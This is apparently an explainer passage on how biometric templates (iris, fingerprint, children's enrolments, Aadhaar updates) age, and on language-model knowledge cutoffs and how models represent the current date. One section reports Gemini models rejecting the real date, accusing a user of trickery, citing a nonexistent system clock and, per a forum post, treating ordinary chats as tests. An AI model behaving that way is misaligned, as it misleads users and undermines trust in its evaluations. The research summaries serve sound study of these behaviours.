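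The same ageing can also look much smaller in a study of average scores than in a study of error rates. Suppose one person's distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the threshold is 0.27. The system wrongly rejects about 0.14% of attempts. If the mean rises by 0.01, the rate more than doubles, to 0.30%. A rise of 0.003, NIST's figure, would increase the rate by about a quarter, from 0.14% to 0.17%.

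The smaller studies are also more vulnerable to changes in conditions. Most of Trokielewicz's images date from either 2003–2004 or 2010–2011, so any difference in procedure between those two periods would look like ageing. The regressions did not account for which eye each score came from, and they explained only about 20% to 35% of the variation in scores. Trokielewicz concluded that ageing might be independent of image quality. Trokielewicz and colleagues later named differences in pupil size as the most likely source of the decline.

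Both sides say that other published studies support them. The university's article lists groups at Michigan State, Clarkson, West Virginia and Warsaw whose results NIST appeared to contradict. Grother and colleagues reread several of the same papers and found that the researchers had left open other causes, such as pupil size or poor images. By their count, only the Notre Dame group claims strong evidence of ageing that such causes cannot explain. Grother and colleagues are a party to the dispute, but an outside group, Mehrotra and colleagues, also reanalysed the Notre Dame images and mainly blamed blur, noise, covered irises and pupil size. For healthy adults, the evidence favours a very slow change in the iris itself. The extra rejections at Notre Dame were still real, and operators of a system with similar cameras and lighting could expect them too.

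### Children's irises over nine years

*Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025) followed 276 children in Potsdam, New York, who joined at ages 4 to 12. Researchers photographed their irises twice a year, with a break during the pandemic, and compared every later picture with those from the child's first session, up to eight and a half years earlier. On average, the matcher VeriEye wrongly rejected 0.20% of the comparisons, and the open-source matcher OpenIris wrongly rejected 0.33%.

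The rates are this low partly because the team chose the thresholds using the same pictures. With the default adult threshold, OpenIris would have rejected 2.65%, about nine times as many as with the new threshold. A programme that enrols children and keeps the adult setting could mistake the extra rejections for ageing.

Errors increased with time, from 0.10% to 0.20% with VeriEye and from 0.07% to 0.33% with OpenIris. But all 164 failed comparisons came from just 26 children, and the failures were mostly due to blur, hair or half-closed eyes. Many of these children matched their old templates again at a later session, so the templates were still usable.

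The researchers attribute the decline in VeriEye's scores to the children's development, including the poorer first pictures of the youngest, and not to template ageing. In their model of those scores, the effect of elapsed time almost vanished when they included age at enrolment, time since enrolment and current age together. However, the first two add up to the third, so a regression can use any two of them but cannot properly separate all three. The researchers describe the change in OpenIris's scores as modest but genuine ageing. Its distances rose by 0.023 to 0.028 over eight years, about half a standard deviation, and the children's current age explained almost none of the rise.

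This contrast is weaker than it appears. By the paper's coefficients, VeriEye's scores also fell by about half a standard deviation in eight years, so the matchers differ mainly in how the researchers explain the decline. That explanation depends on separating a child's change in age from elapsed time, but the two had a correlation above 0.99 in these data. Also, if a child's development makes an old template match less well, that is reference ageing under the ISO definition, because development is a change in the body over time.

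The evidence that the algorithm matters is firmer. Both programs compared the same pictures, but of the 164 failed comparisons, OpenIris alone rejected 92, VeriEye alone rejected 20, and both rejected 52. In 29 of the 92 cases, OpenIris had apparently failed to find the edge of the pupil, although the pictures were of acceptable quality. A rise in one program's errors is therefore not enough to show that the eye has changed. A stable score does not prove that the eye is unchanged either, because a program that measures coarser texture may miss a real change that a finer one detects.

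The owner of a system can narrow down why an iris no longer matches its template by finding out what restores the match, which is how Tabassi and colleagues sort the causes. The operator can replace a failed lamp, and the user can open their eyes wider. A hand tremor or other movement caused by illness may require a redesigned camera with a shorter exposure. An irreversible change in the iris is the likely cause only if none of this helps, and the template itself is out of date only in that case.

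Venkataswamy and colleagues suggest that a good enrolment at age seven or later could stay valid for 10 to 12 years, though the longest gap they studied was eight and a half years. The estimate also assumes a good first picture, which is hard to get from young children. Children who enrolled at 10 to 12 scored about half a standard deviation better than those who enrolled at 4 or 5.

### A measure of permanence for fingerprints

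Fingerprint scores also depend on conditions, because dry air, a scratched sensor or an inexperienced operator can spoil a print. Harvey, Campbell and Adler, in *Characterization of biometric template aging in a multi-year, multi-vendor longitudinal fingerprint matching*, devised a way to remove such effects. They define permanence as the share of genuine attempts that succeed after some time, divided by the share that succeeded at the start:

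permanence = (1 − FNMR after the interval) / (1 − FNMR at the start)

The false match rate has to be the same both times, so that a system can't appear stable by accepting more false matches. If the FNMR rises from 2% to 5%, permanence is 0.95/0.98, or about 97%. A value of 100% means no loss, but a poor system can also get 100%, for example if it rejects half of its users both times.

The measure needs an estimate of how much scores fell because of time alone. Harvey and colleagues enrolled and verified people's fingerprints at every visit, in 2006, 2008, 2012 and 2013. They assume that conditions at each visit add one fixed amount to the score for every enrolment and another for every verification. Suppose a finger's true score is 100 on the same day and 94 after seven years. Conditions in 2006 add 3 points for enrolments and 1 for verifications, while conditions in 2013 subtract 2 points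 for enrolments and 5 for verifications.

| | Verified in 2006 | Verified in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in 2006 | 104 | 92 |
| Enrolled in 2013 | 93 | 93 |

Comparing the 2006 template with the prints from 2006 and then 2013 gives an apparent loss of 12 points, twice the true figure. Harvey and colleagues also compare the 2013 template with the prints from both years. The two comparisons across years average 92.5 and the two within a single year average 98.5, a difference of 6 points, which is the true loss. Each visit's effects enter both averages equally, so they cancel out.

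The researchers average these differences over all fingers, both for genuine pairs and for pairs from different people. They then shift the same-visit scores by the average change, adjust the threshold to keep the false match rate fixed, and count how many genuine scores still pass. Permanence is that count divided by the original count. The method assumes that an old template and a new print match as well as a new template and an old print. This may not hold if, for example, a finger has lost details through wear and the matcher lowers the score when a print shows details missing from the template.

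About 200 people took part in each of the four years, and more than 70 took part in all of them. After seven years, permanence was below 100% for eight of the ten devices with results. Those eight ranged from 92.4% to 99.5%, with the second lowest at 95.5%. At a permanence of 92.4%, a device that wrongly rejected 2% of attempts at the start would wrongly reject about 9.5% seven years later.

Two devices showed no loss. Their genuine scores stayed so far above impostor scores that almost any decline would have gone unnoticed in a study of this size. Mostly the same people used all the devices, so differences between their fingers cannot explain much of the range. Harvey and colleagues conclude that template ageing depends on the whole system, not just the finger, and recommend that owners plan for template updates or periodic re-enrolment.

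### Children's fingerprints and compulsory updates

The youngest participant in the fingerprint study was 15 at the last collection, so its figures don't apply to young children. Venkataswamy and colleagues note that a child's prints vary more over time because fingers grow and skin elasticity changes with age. Grother (2014) concludes in *Biometric Ageing*, a talk on identity cards, that biometrics generally age slowly enough for a card to need replacing first, except in children.

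India's Aadhaar programme, which gives residents an identity number linked to their biometrics, schedules biometric updates by age. It takes no fingerprints or iris scans from children under five, because it considers these features too immature. It requires them at five and again at fifteen, according to Business Today's *UIDAI waives biometric update fees for 6 crore children aged 7-15* (2025). The "update" at five is therefore a first recording, which the update at fifteen replaces. Canada's NEXUS instead renews children's enrolments every five years.

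The nine-year iris study gives limited guidance on Aadhaar's ten-year interval. It suggests that many irises would still match, but it did not follow anyone for ten years, and five-year-olds were among those with the weakest templates. Fingerprints may need replacing sooner, and a programme that renews both at one visit has to base the date on whichever changes faster.

Many families miss the dates for compulsory biometric updates. In September 2025, about 170 million Aadhaar numbers had one outstanding, according to the Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025). Updates had been free only at ages 5 to 7 and 15 to 17, and cost 125 rupees otherwise. UIDAI waived the fee for about 60 million children aged 7 to 15 for a year from October 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI Waives Charges for Aadhaar Biometric Updates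 for Children Aged 7–15* (2025).

It also began holding update camps in schools, which can now see which pupils are overdue. IANS's *UIDAI completes over 2 crore biometric updates for schoolchildren under Aadhaar drive* reports that the campaign had completed more than 20 million updates by August 2026. That is about 12% of the number outstanding a year earlier, and more updates fall due every day as children turn five or fifteen. Until a teenager has their second update, the system may still compare their fingerprints with those taken when they were five.

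## Why a language model has more than one knowledge cutoff

A fingerprint template has one recording date, but a language model learns from many documents written at different times, so no single date describes how old its knowledge is. Besides the training cutoff, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a reliable cutoff, the date up to which it considers a model's knowledge dependable. Outside researchers estimate an effective cutoff, the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a given source or topic. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the training cutoff.

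### The dates developers give

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current Claude models. One of them, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, which reached Amazon's cloud service on 8 September, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

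The table adds three older models, with cutoffs from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google's *Gemini models*. It counts whole months from the end of the cutoff month. The Gemini release dates are the dates Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists for each model's card (a short official description).

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
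| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | 2 September 2026 | 5 (some domains 19) |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 9 |

Some gap is unavoidable because the developer has to train and test the model after collecting the text. The gap grows as long as people use the model. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, 16 months after its cutoff. For a post that gets a new holder every four years on average, the constant-rate formula gives a 28% chance that the name in the training text will be out of date by then.

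Google's two dates probably reflect how it built the model. January 2025 is the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on an earlier member, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google seems to have added newer material in some domains and left others as they were. The card doesn't name the domains, so a user with a question about tax law, for example, can't tell which date applies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives only March 2026, but the card for the next model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, includes the warning about January 2025.

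Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for a model to account for how much recent text was in its training data. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the company trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025. Its model documentation puts the same model's reliable cutoff five months earlier, in February 2025. The reliable cutoff is the date through which Anthropic considers a model's knowledge extensive enough to depend on. A model trained on data up to July 2025 may have seen too few reports of a June event to answer questions about it correctly. The two dates are the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the last month before the cutoff may still have less coverage than the same month a year earlier.

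### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an election produces 100 web pages in its first month and 10 in each later month. If the developer stops collecting text one month after the election, the model learns from 100 pages about it. It learns from 330 pages about an election that had the same coverage but took place two years before the cutoff. The older election also appears in more kinds of text, such as encyclopedias, court rulings and exam questions, which helps the model answer unusually worded questions about it.

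New collections of web text also contain many old pages. A web crawler, the program that gathers the pages, records what is online on the day it visits, so a page last edited in 2018 enters a 2026 crawl with its 2018 contents. Copies of encyclopedia articles stay on other websites for years after the original has changed. The crawl date is therefore only the latest possible date for any of the text.

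Developers remove duplicates from training data so the model doesn't process the same text thousands of times, but this works poorly on successive versions of a document. A program that looks only for exact copies will treat two versions as different pages if one character has changed. Other programs cut each page into short overlapping runs of words and compare the runs. Suppose two versions of an article share 700 runs and each has 150 that the other lacks, so they overlap by 70% (700 of 1,000 runs). If the program removes only pages that overlap by 80% or more, both versions stay. With a threshold of 70% or lower, it would remove one, but it may remove the newer one unless it checks the dates.

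The model trains on every version of a page that remains in the data. Suppose six old copies of a town's page name Adams as mayor and two recent ones name Brown. With no other clue to the date, the model will learn to assign Adams a probability of about 75%. The training text includes the new mayor's name, but the model's effective cutoff for this page is still during Adams's term.

### Finding the version a model knows best

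Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues set out to measure this in *Dated Data* (2024). Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes the method. The researchers collected versions of the same documents from many different dates and measured how well a model predicted the text of each version. They then looked for the date after which the predictions began to get worse.

Their measure was perplexity. For a text of *N* words, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, it is

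perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln *p* over all words) / *N*)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. Suppose two versions of a ten-word sentence differ only in a mayor's name. The model gives each of the nine shared words a probability of 0.5, the old name 0.4 and the new name 0.01. The old version then has a perplexity of 2.05 and the new one 2.96, which shows that the model fits the old version better without anyone having to ask it who the mayor is.

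Over a longer history, the results for one article might look like this:

| Version from | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

The 2021 version fits best, so the effective cutoff for this article is 2021, even if the developer states 2023. One article is weak evidence, because an edit can make a text harder to predict for reasons unrelated to its date, for example by adding a list of foreign names. These effects tend to average out over many articles.

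The effective cutoff was often much earlier than the stated one. The researchers could trace the reason for some models because they had the training text. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the text and processing code for its Olmo models, so the team could check which versions of a document the training data included. They found old pages in recent crawls and old versions that duplicate removal had missed. They ran the same test on some closed models but, as Marone told Ai2, could not verify those results in the same way.

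The models in *Dated Data* are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps it found is a poor guide to any gaps in Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The method is hard to repeat on the newest commercial models because it needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which developers often don't provide. However, the causes the paper identified can affect any model trained on web crawls.

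### Testing a model on dated events

A method that needs only a model's answers can cover far more models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven questions a week. The team used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items, then selected by hand only those that nobody could reliably have answered before the news came out. For example, they kept a question about the date of an actor's death but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday falls on 5 May every year.

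Each model had instructions to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0, 1 or 2. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83.

The researchers ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates at which the average changed abruptly. The algorithm splits the series into segments and adds up how far each score lies from the average of its segment. Every extra break lowers this total, so the algorithm adds a fixed penalty for each break and looks for the set of breaks with the lowest total, including penalties.

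Suppose eight scores in date order are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Their average is 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. A break in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and reduces the total to 1.5. If each break adds a penalty of 1, the algorithm keeps this one because it reduces the total by 4.5. The best second break would reduce the total by only another 0.25, so the algorithm stops at one. The number of breaks isn't fixed in advance, so the algorithm can find several cutoffs in one model.

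Some errors remain because a model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time, and the scoring model may give credit to a plausible wrong answer, such as that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025. To measure the effect, Pęzik and colleagues tested a model that rarely refused to answer. It got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, too few to hide the break.

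Refusals are harder to interpret. A developer can train a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, even if the training text goes further, and the scores then drop at that date. The researchers therefore tracked refusals separately, but when refusals rise at the same date as scores drop, the cause could be either this training or the end of the training text.

### Models with several breaks

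Of the 35 models, 22 had more than one break. The table lists seven examples, with the cutoff date each model gave when the researchers asked for it.

| Model (developer) | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
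| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4 nearly has a single sharp cutoff. It averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events until November 2024, after which its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It still answered some questions correctly about events in the nearly two years before its stated cutoff, but fewer than for earlier events, and it refused almost half.

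Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the models. Judged by the last measured break, the stated date was usually too late. It was later than the break for 17 models, in the same month for three and earlier for three. The median difference was three months, but the gap was ten months for GPT-OSS-120B and a year for GPT-OSS-20B.

The cause of the early breaks is less clear. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained Sonnet 4 on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material. That would explain one model's break, but 11 models from nine developers had their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. A shared cause is more likely, such as a popular collection of web text with less material about later events. The questions may also have become harder at that point.

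Model size also affects the measured cutoff. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini have the same stated cutoff, but only the smaller model had a break in February 2023. In all five pairs of models from the same family with the same stated cutoff, the smaller model's last break came earlier. The difference was four months for Gemma 3, six for Llama 3.1 and seven for Claude 3. If both models in a pair were trained on the same text, the likely reason is that a small model needs more repetitions of a fact to retain it, and recent events have had less time to be repeated. A measured cutoff therefore depends on how much a model retains as well as on its training text.

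The two methods can also give different effective cutoffs for the same model. *Dated Data* measured which version of a document a model fits best, while LLMLagBench tested whether it can answer questions about news. A model might learn from news reports that a company appointed a new chief executive in March and answer a question about it correctly, but still name the old one when writing a company profile, because most profiles in its training text did.

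### Why a model can't report its own cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff is the simplest way to find it, but the answers are unreliable. Of the 23 models in LLMLagBench with a developer-stated cutoff, six gave the same month as their developer and 17 gave an earlier one. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years too early.

A model has no access to the dates of the files it learned from. It answers a question about its cutoff like any other, by producing words that are likely given its training. Its pretraining text contains almost nothing about the model itself, which did not yet exist, but a good deal about older models. OpenAI stated a cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the first ChatGPT, and people quoted that date widely online. Both GPT-OSS models gave that same month as their cutoff, and several models from other developers also gave a date in 2021.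 They were probably repeating what people had written about ChatGPT.

A developer can correct a model's self-reported cutoff by teaching it a date in post-training or by including one in the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. The maintainers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, have said that self-reported cutoffs are unreliable because the models are not trained to identify themselves, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026). Four of the six models that gave the same cutoff as their developer were Meta's Llama models, which suggests Meta had supplied the date. A model that has been given a date only repeats it. Llama 3.1 70B gave December 2023, as Meta does, but its accuracy had already dropped on material from September.

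A model can also give a cutoff date that is too early, because its training data contains relatively little text about the last few months before the cutoff. Researchers have tried to get a better estimate from the verb tenses a model uses for dated events.

Users who trust a model's self-reported cutoff can draw the wrong conclusion about which model they are using. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user said that GPT-5.5 had given its cutoff as June 2024 when asked in May 2026. The user suspected that OpenAI had secretly switched the account to an older model. The answer was weak evidence of a switch, because so many models give dates that are too early. A better test would have been to turn off web search and ask about several unpredictable events from after June 2024. Correct answers would have shown that the model's knowledge extended past the date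 it reported. Refusals would have been inconclusive, since the model might have been trained to decline.

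## How a language model represents the current date

A model needs today's date and its own cutoff to work out how old its knowledge is, but it can observe neither. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and that the model rejected his statement that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused him of trickery and apologised once it had access to current information.

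Gemini 3's training data has a cutoff of January 2025, so almost any mention of November 2025 in it was a forecast, a plan or fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model often treated ordinary conversations as tests in a fabricated setting.

The problem began before Gemini 3. In April 2025, a user described telling Gemini 2.5 the correct date in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. The model's written reasoning listed a typing error as the most likely explanation. Its answer gave the year as 2024 and cited an "internal system clock", which language models don't have. Another user in the thread had asked the model for help with a network fault. The model kept attributing the fault to a wrong system date, so the user looked for a date problem that didn't exist.

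### Two measures of a model's current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) uses two measures of the year a language model treats as current. One is the declarative year, which is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers calculated it by averaging the model's answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

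The associative year comes from grammar. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", so the verb a model predicts after "In [year] there" shows whether it handles that year as past or future. For each year *y*, the researchers added up the probabilities of five words:

past(*y*) = P(was) + P(were)

future(*y*) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

associative year = the first *y* for which past(*y*) < future(*y*)

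The present-tense forms count as future because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". On average, the five words together received more than 90% of the probability, so the measure leaves out little of what the model predicts.

Suppose that after "In 2023 there" a model gives "was" a probability of 0.30, "were" 0.12, "is" 0.20, "are" 0.12 and "will" 0.18. The past forms add up to 0.42 and the others to 0.50. The same sums for the neighbouring years might be:

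| Year in the prompt | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was, were | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| is, are, will | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The associative year is 2023, the first year in which the bottom row is larger.

This test works on base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Across 13 base models with cutoffs between 2020 and 2023, the associative year differed from the pretraining cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was a year or two too early for eight models and a year too late for one. A version of the test that adds a month to the prompt had an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from one model, whose cutoff the test placed in January 2029, five years too late.

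Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this with an average error of 2.71 years for the perplexity method in *Dated Data*. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method estimates the effective cutoff of a source such as Wikipedia, which can be earlier than the training cutoff. The verb test is the better way to estimate when a developer stopped collecting text, but it does not show how current the model's knowledge of any subject is.

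The verb result held for other sentences, including ones with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021", but it did not hold for facts. The researchers asked two sizes of Ai2's Olmo 2 model about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of the prompts, and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%. Their associative years were 2023 and 2024, so a model can use verbs as if the year were 2023 and still name an Olympic host from years earlier.

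### Where a model learns each year

The associative year comes from pretraining. Olmo 2 is pretrained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one. From the first stage to the second, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The training text changed in the same direction. In counts of the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of the text, the tense switched from past to future at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. The associative year then stayed about the same through post-training.

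The base models did not consistently give the same year as the current one. After pretraining, the smaller Olmo 2 model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, trains a model on example requests and answers. After this step, the model answered 2023 to every prompt, and the probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%.

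To find out which part of the examples caused this, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on one year, but it was 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the model give one consistent year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year.

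Gemini's rejection of the date seems to come from the same step. A team at Google DeepMind measured the behaviour with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. They fine-tuned two versions of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 requests from Olmo's training data, varying only the source of the example answers. The version trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro was confused about dates, while the version trained on the answers in Olmo's data was not. Both versions had the same pretraining, so an old pretraining cutoff cannot be the whole explanation.

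Requests that mention dates had the most influence on the confusion, although they were only a small part of the data. When the team used Olmo's answers for those requests and Gemini's for all the others, the confusion went away. Deleting the requests had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to produce the confusion. A developer who wants to fix it probably has to add examples that handle dates well.

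### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the parts of the larger Olmo 2 model that produce each year. A model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every piece of a word. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with different years, usually one past and one future, and copied a single component of those numbers from one run into the other. They found a component that, when copied at the last piece of the year from layer 4 to layer 22, switched the verb to the tense of the copied year. A randomly chosen component gave the expected tense only in the 14% of pairs where the tense did not need to change.

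For the declarative year, they switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and measured how much the predicted year changed. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the verb test, switching off parts had the most effect at the year in the early layers and at the last word in the later layers.

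Some of this contrast comes from the prompts themselves. "In 2021 there" contains a year for the model to process, unlike "What is the current year?", so the two could hardly depend on the same words. Attempts to change one year mostly left the other unchanged, which is stronger evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

### Attempts to change the year

The researchers tried three methods on versions of the smaller Olmo 2, which has about one billion internal numbers. They wrote "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. They also fine-tuned the model on examples with shifted years, and they tried weight editing, which changes a small part of the model's internal numbers to alter a chosen association. Each cell in the table gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

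| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Edit aimed at the declarative year | 1988 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the associative year | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 | 2022 / 2223 |

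Over all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, a model fine-tuned with a system prompt stating the year used such a prompt to produce exactly the right declarative year in 94.6% of cases and the right associative year in 1.7%. Without that fine-tuning, the model produced the right declarative year in only 50.7% of cases, so a model has to learn to use the date it receives.

Fine-tuning moved the associative year only when the target year was fairly close to the old one. Weight editing could move either year a long way but left the other almost unchanged. Applying both edits to one model might move both years, but the study reports only separate edits.

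The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for ordinary use. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, and only 12 of the 351 targets fall in that range. A deployed model usually needs to move its date forward by a year or two rather than two centuries. The prompt produced the right associative year for 2029, but this may have been luck, since a target of 2041 gave 2024.

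Larger models did not reliably do better. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on nine other open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time, but the associative year matched the target in 1.1% of cases for the smaller model and 53.3% for the larger. Gemma3-27B, however, did worse on this measure than Gemma3-4B.

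These results suggest that a model can repeat the date in its prompt and still write as if the year were earlier. They do not show that it will reason badly about dates, because choosing between "was" and "will" is a single prediction based on patterns learned in training, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can subtract one date from another. The study used open models that were small compared with the leading commercial ones, and it did not test whether a model with an old associative year gives more outdated answers.

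### Writing today's date in the prompt

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) directly tested the effect on facts, using current commercial models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The researchers gave models an old address and asked which province it was in. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned about the reform, meaning they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

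When the question gave no date, most of the 20 models answered with the older fact even though they had learned the newer one. Fourteen of them gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, six models got every address right.

Putting today's date in the system prompt had much less effect. Phan and Nguyen tested 12 models on 80 addresses that left out the province, with written reasoning switched off. Even with the date in the system prompt, ten of the models gave only the old province for 68–100% of the addresses. The researchers also tried the "As of" wording in the question itself with eight of the models. This reduced outdated answers for all eight, by 74 percentage points for GPT-6, but most of them still gave many outdated answers.

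Reasoning helped mainly when the date was in the question. When the date was in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province for 70–78% of addresses, even with reasoning on. When the question began with "As of" and the date, seven of eight reasoning models never gave only the old province.

Five of six models without reasoning never called an available tool that looks up the date. When the researchers supplied the tool's result anyway, or gave the date in an earlier turn, 69–99% of answers still contained only the old province.

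Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the present, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. A question that uses an old address with an abolished district can reasonably be read as being about the old map, so the researchers checked this by asking about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, so the old address had probably led them to answer from the old map. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform, which the wording of the question does not explain.

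The study covers one reform in one language, and the researchers designed the comparison of date positions after seeing their main results. Most figures come from single runs, and repeats of some tests varied by up to 10 points.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined four open base models on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as heads of government and football coaches. When the question had no date, the models preferred the older name in 4–10% of the changes for which they could produce the newer one. Adding a date to the question restored the newer name in 61–81% of those cases.

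Adding a date to a question can also cause new mistakes. In the Vietnamese test, some wards were in provinces that the reform did not change. When the question included a recent date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on this group fell by about 20 points. A service that adds dates to its users' questions should therefore also test how the dates affect answers about facts that have not changed.

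Changing the date in a language model's prompt can change its answers even to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on standard tests, varying only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, scores differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on school mathematics. The difference between two ordinary dates would usually be smaller.

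No date was consistently better than another. On a given date, two models' scores moved in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. In one model that the researchers examined more closely, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did, so any change to the prompt may have this effect. The date differs from other wording because some providers insert it automatically, where the user cannot see it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing models remove the date from the prompt, or use the same date throughout and report it.

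## How often outdated knowledge produces wrong answers

Early work on this problem measured how well language models predict new text. Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the usual tests ignored time, and that models should be tested on text written after their training period because people use translation and dialogue systems on such text. They found that models' predictions got worse the longer after the training period the text was written.

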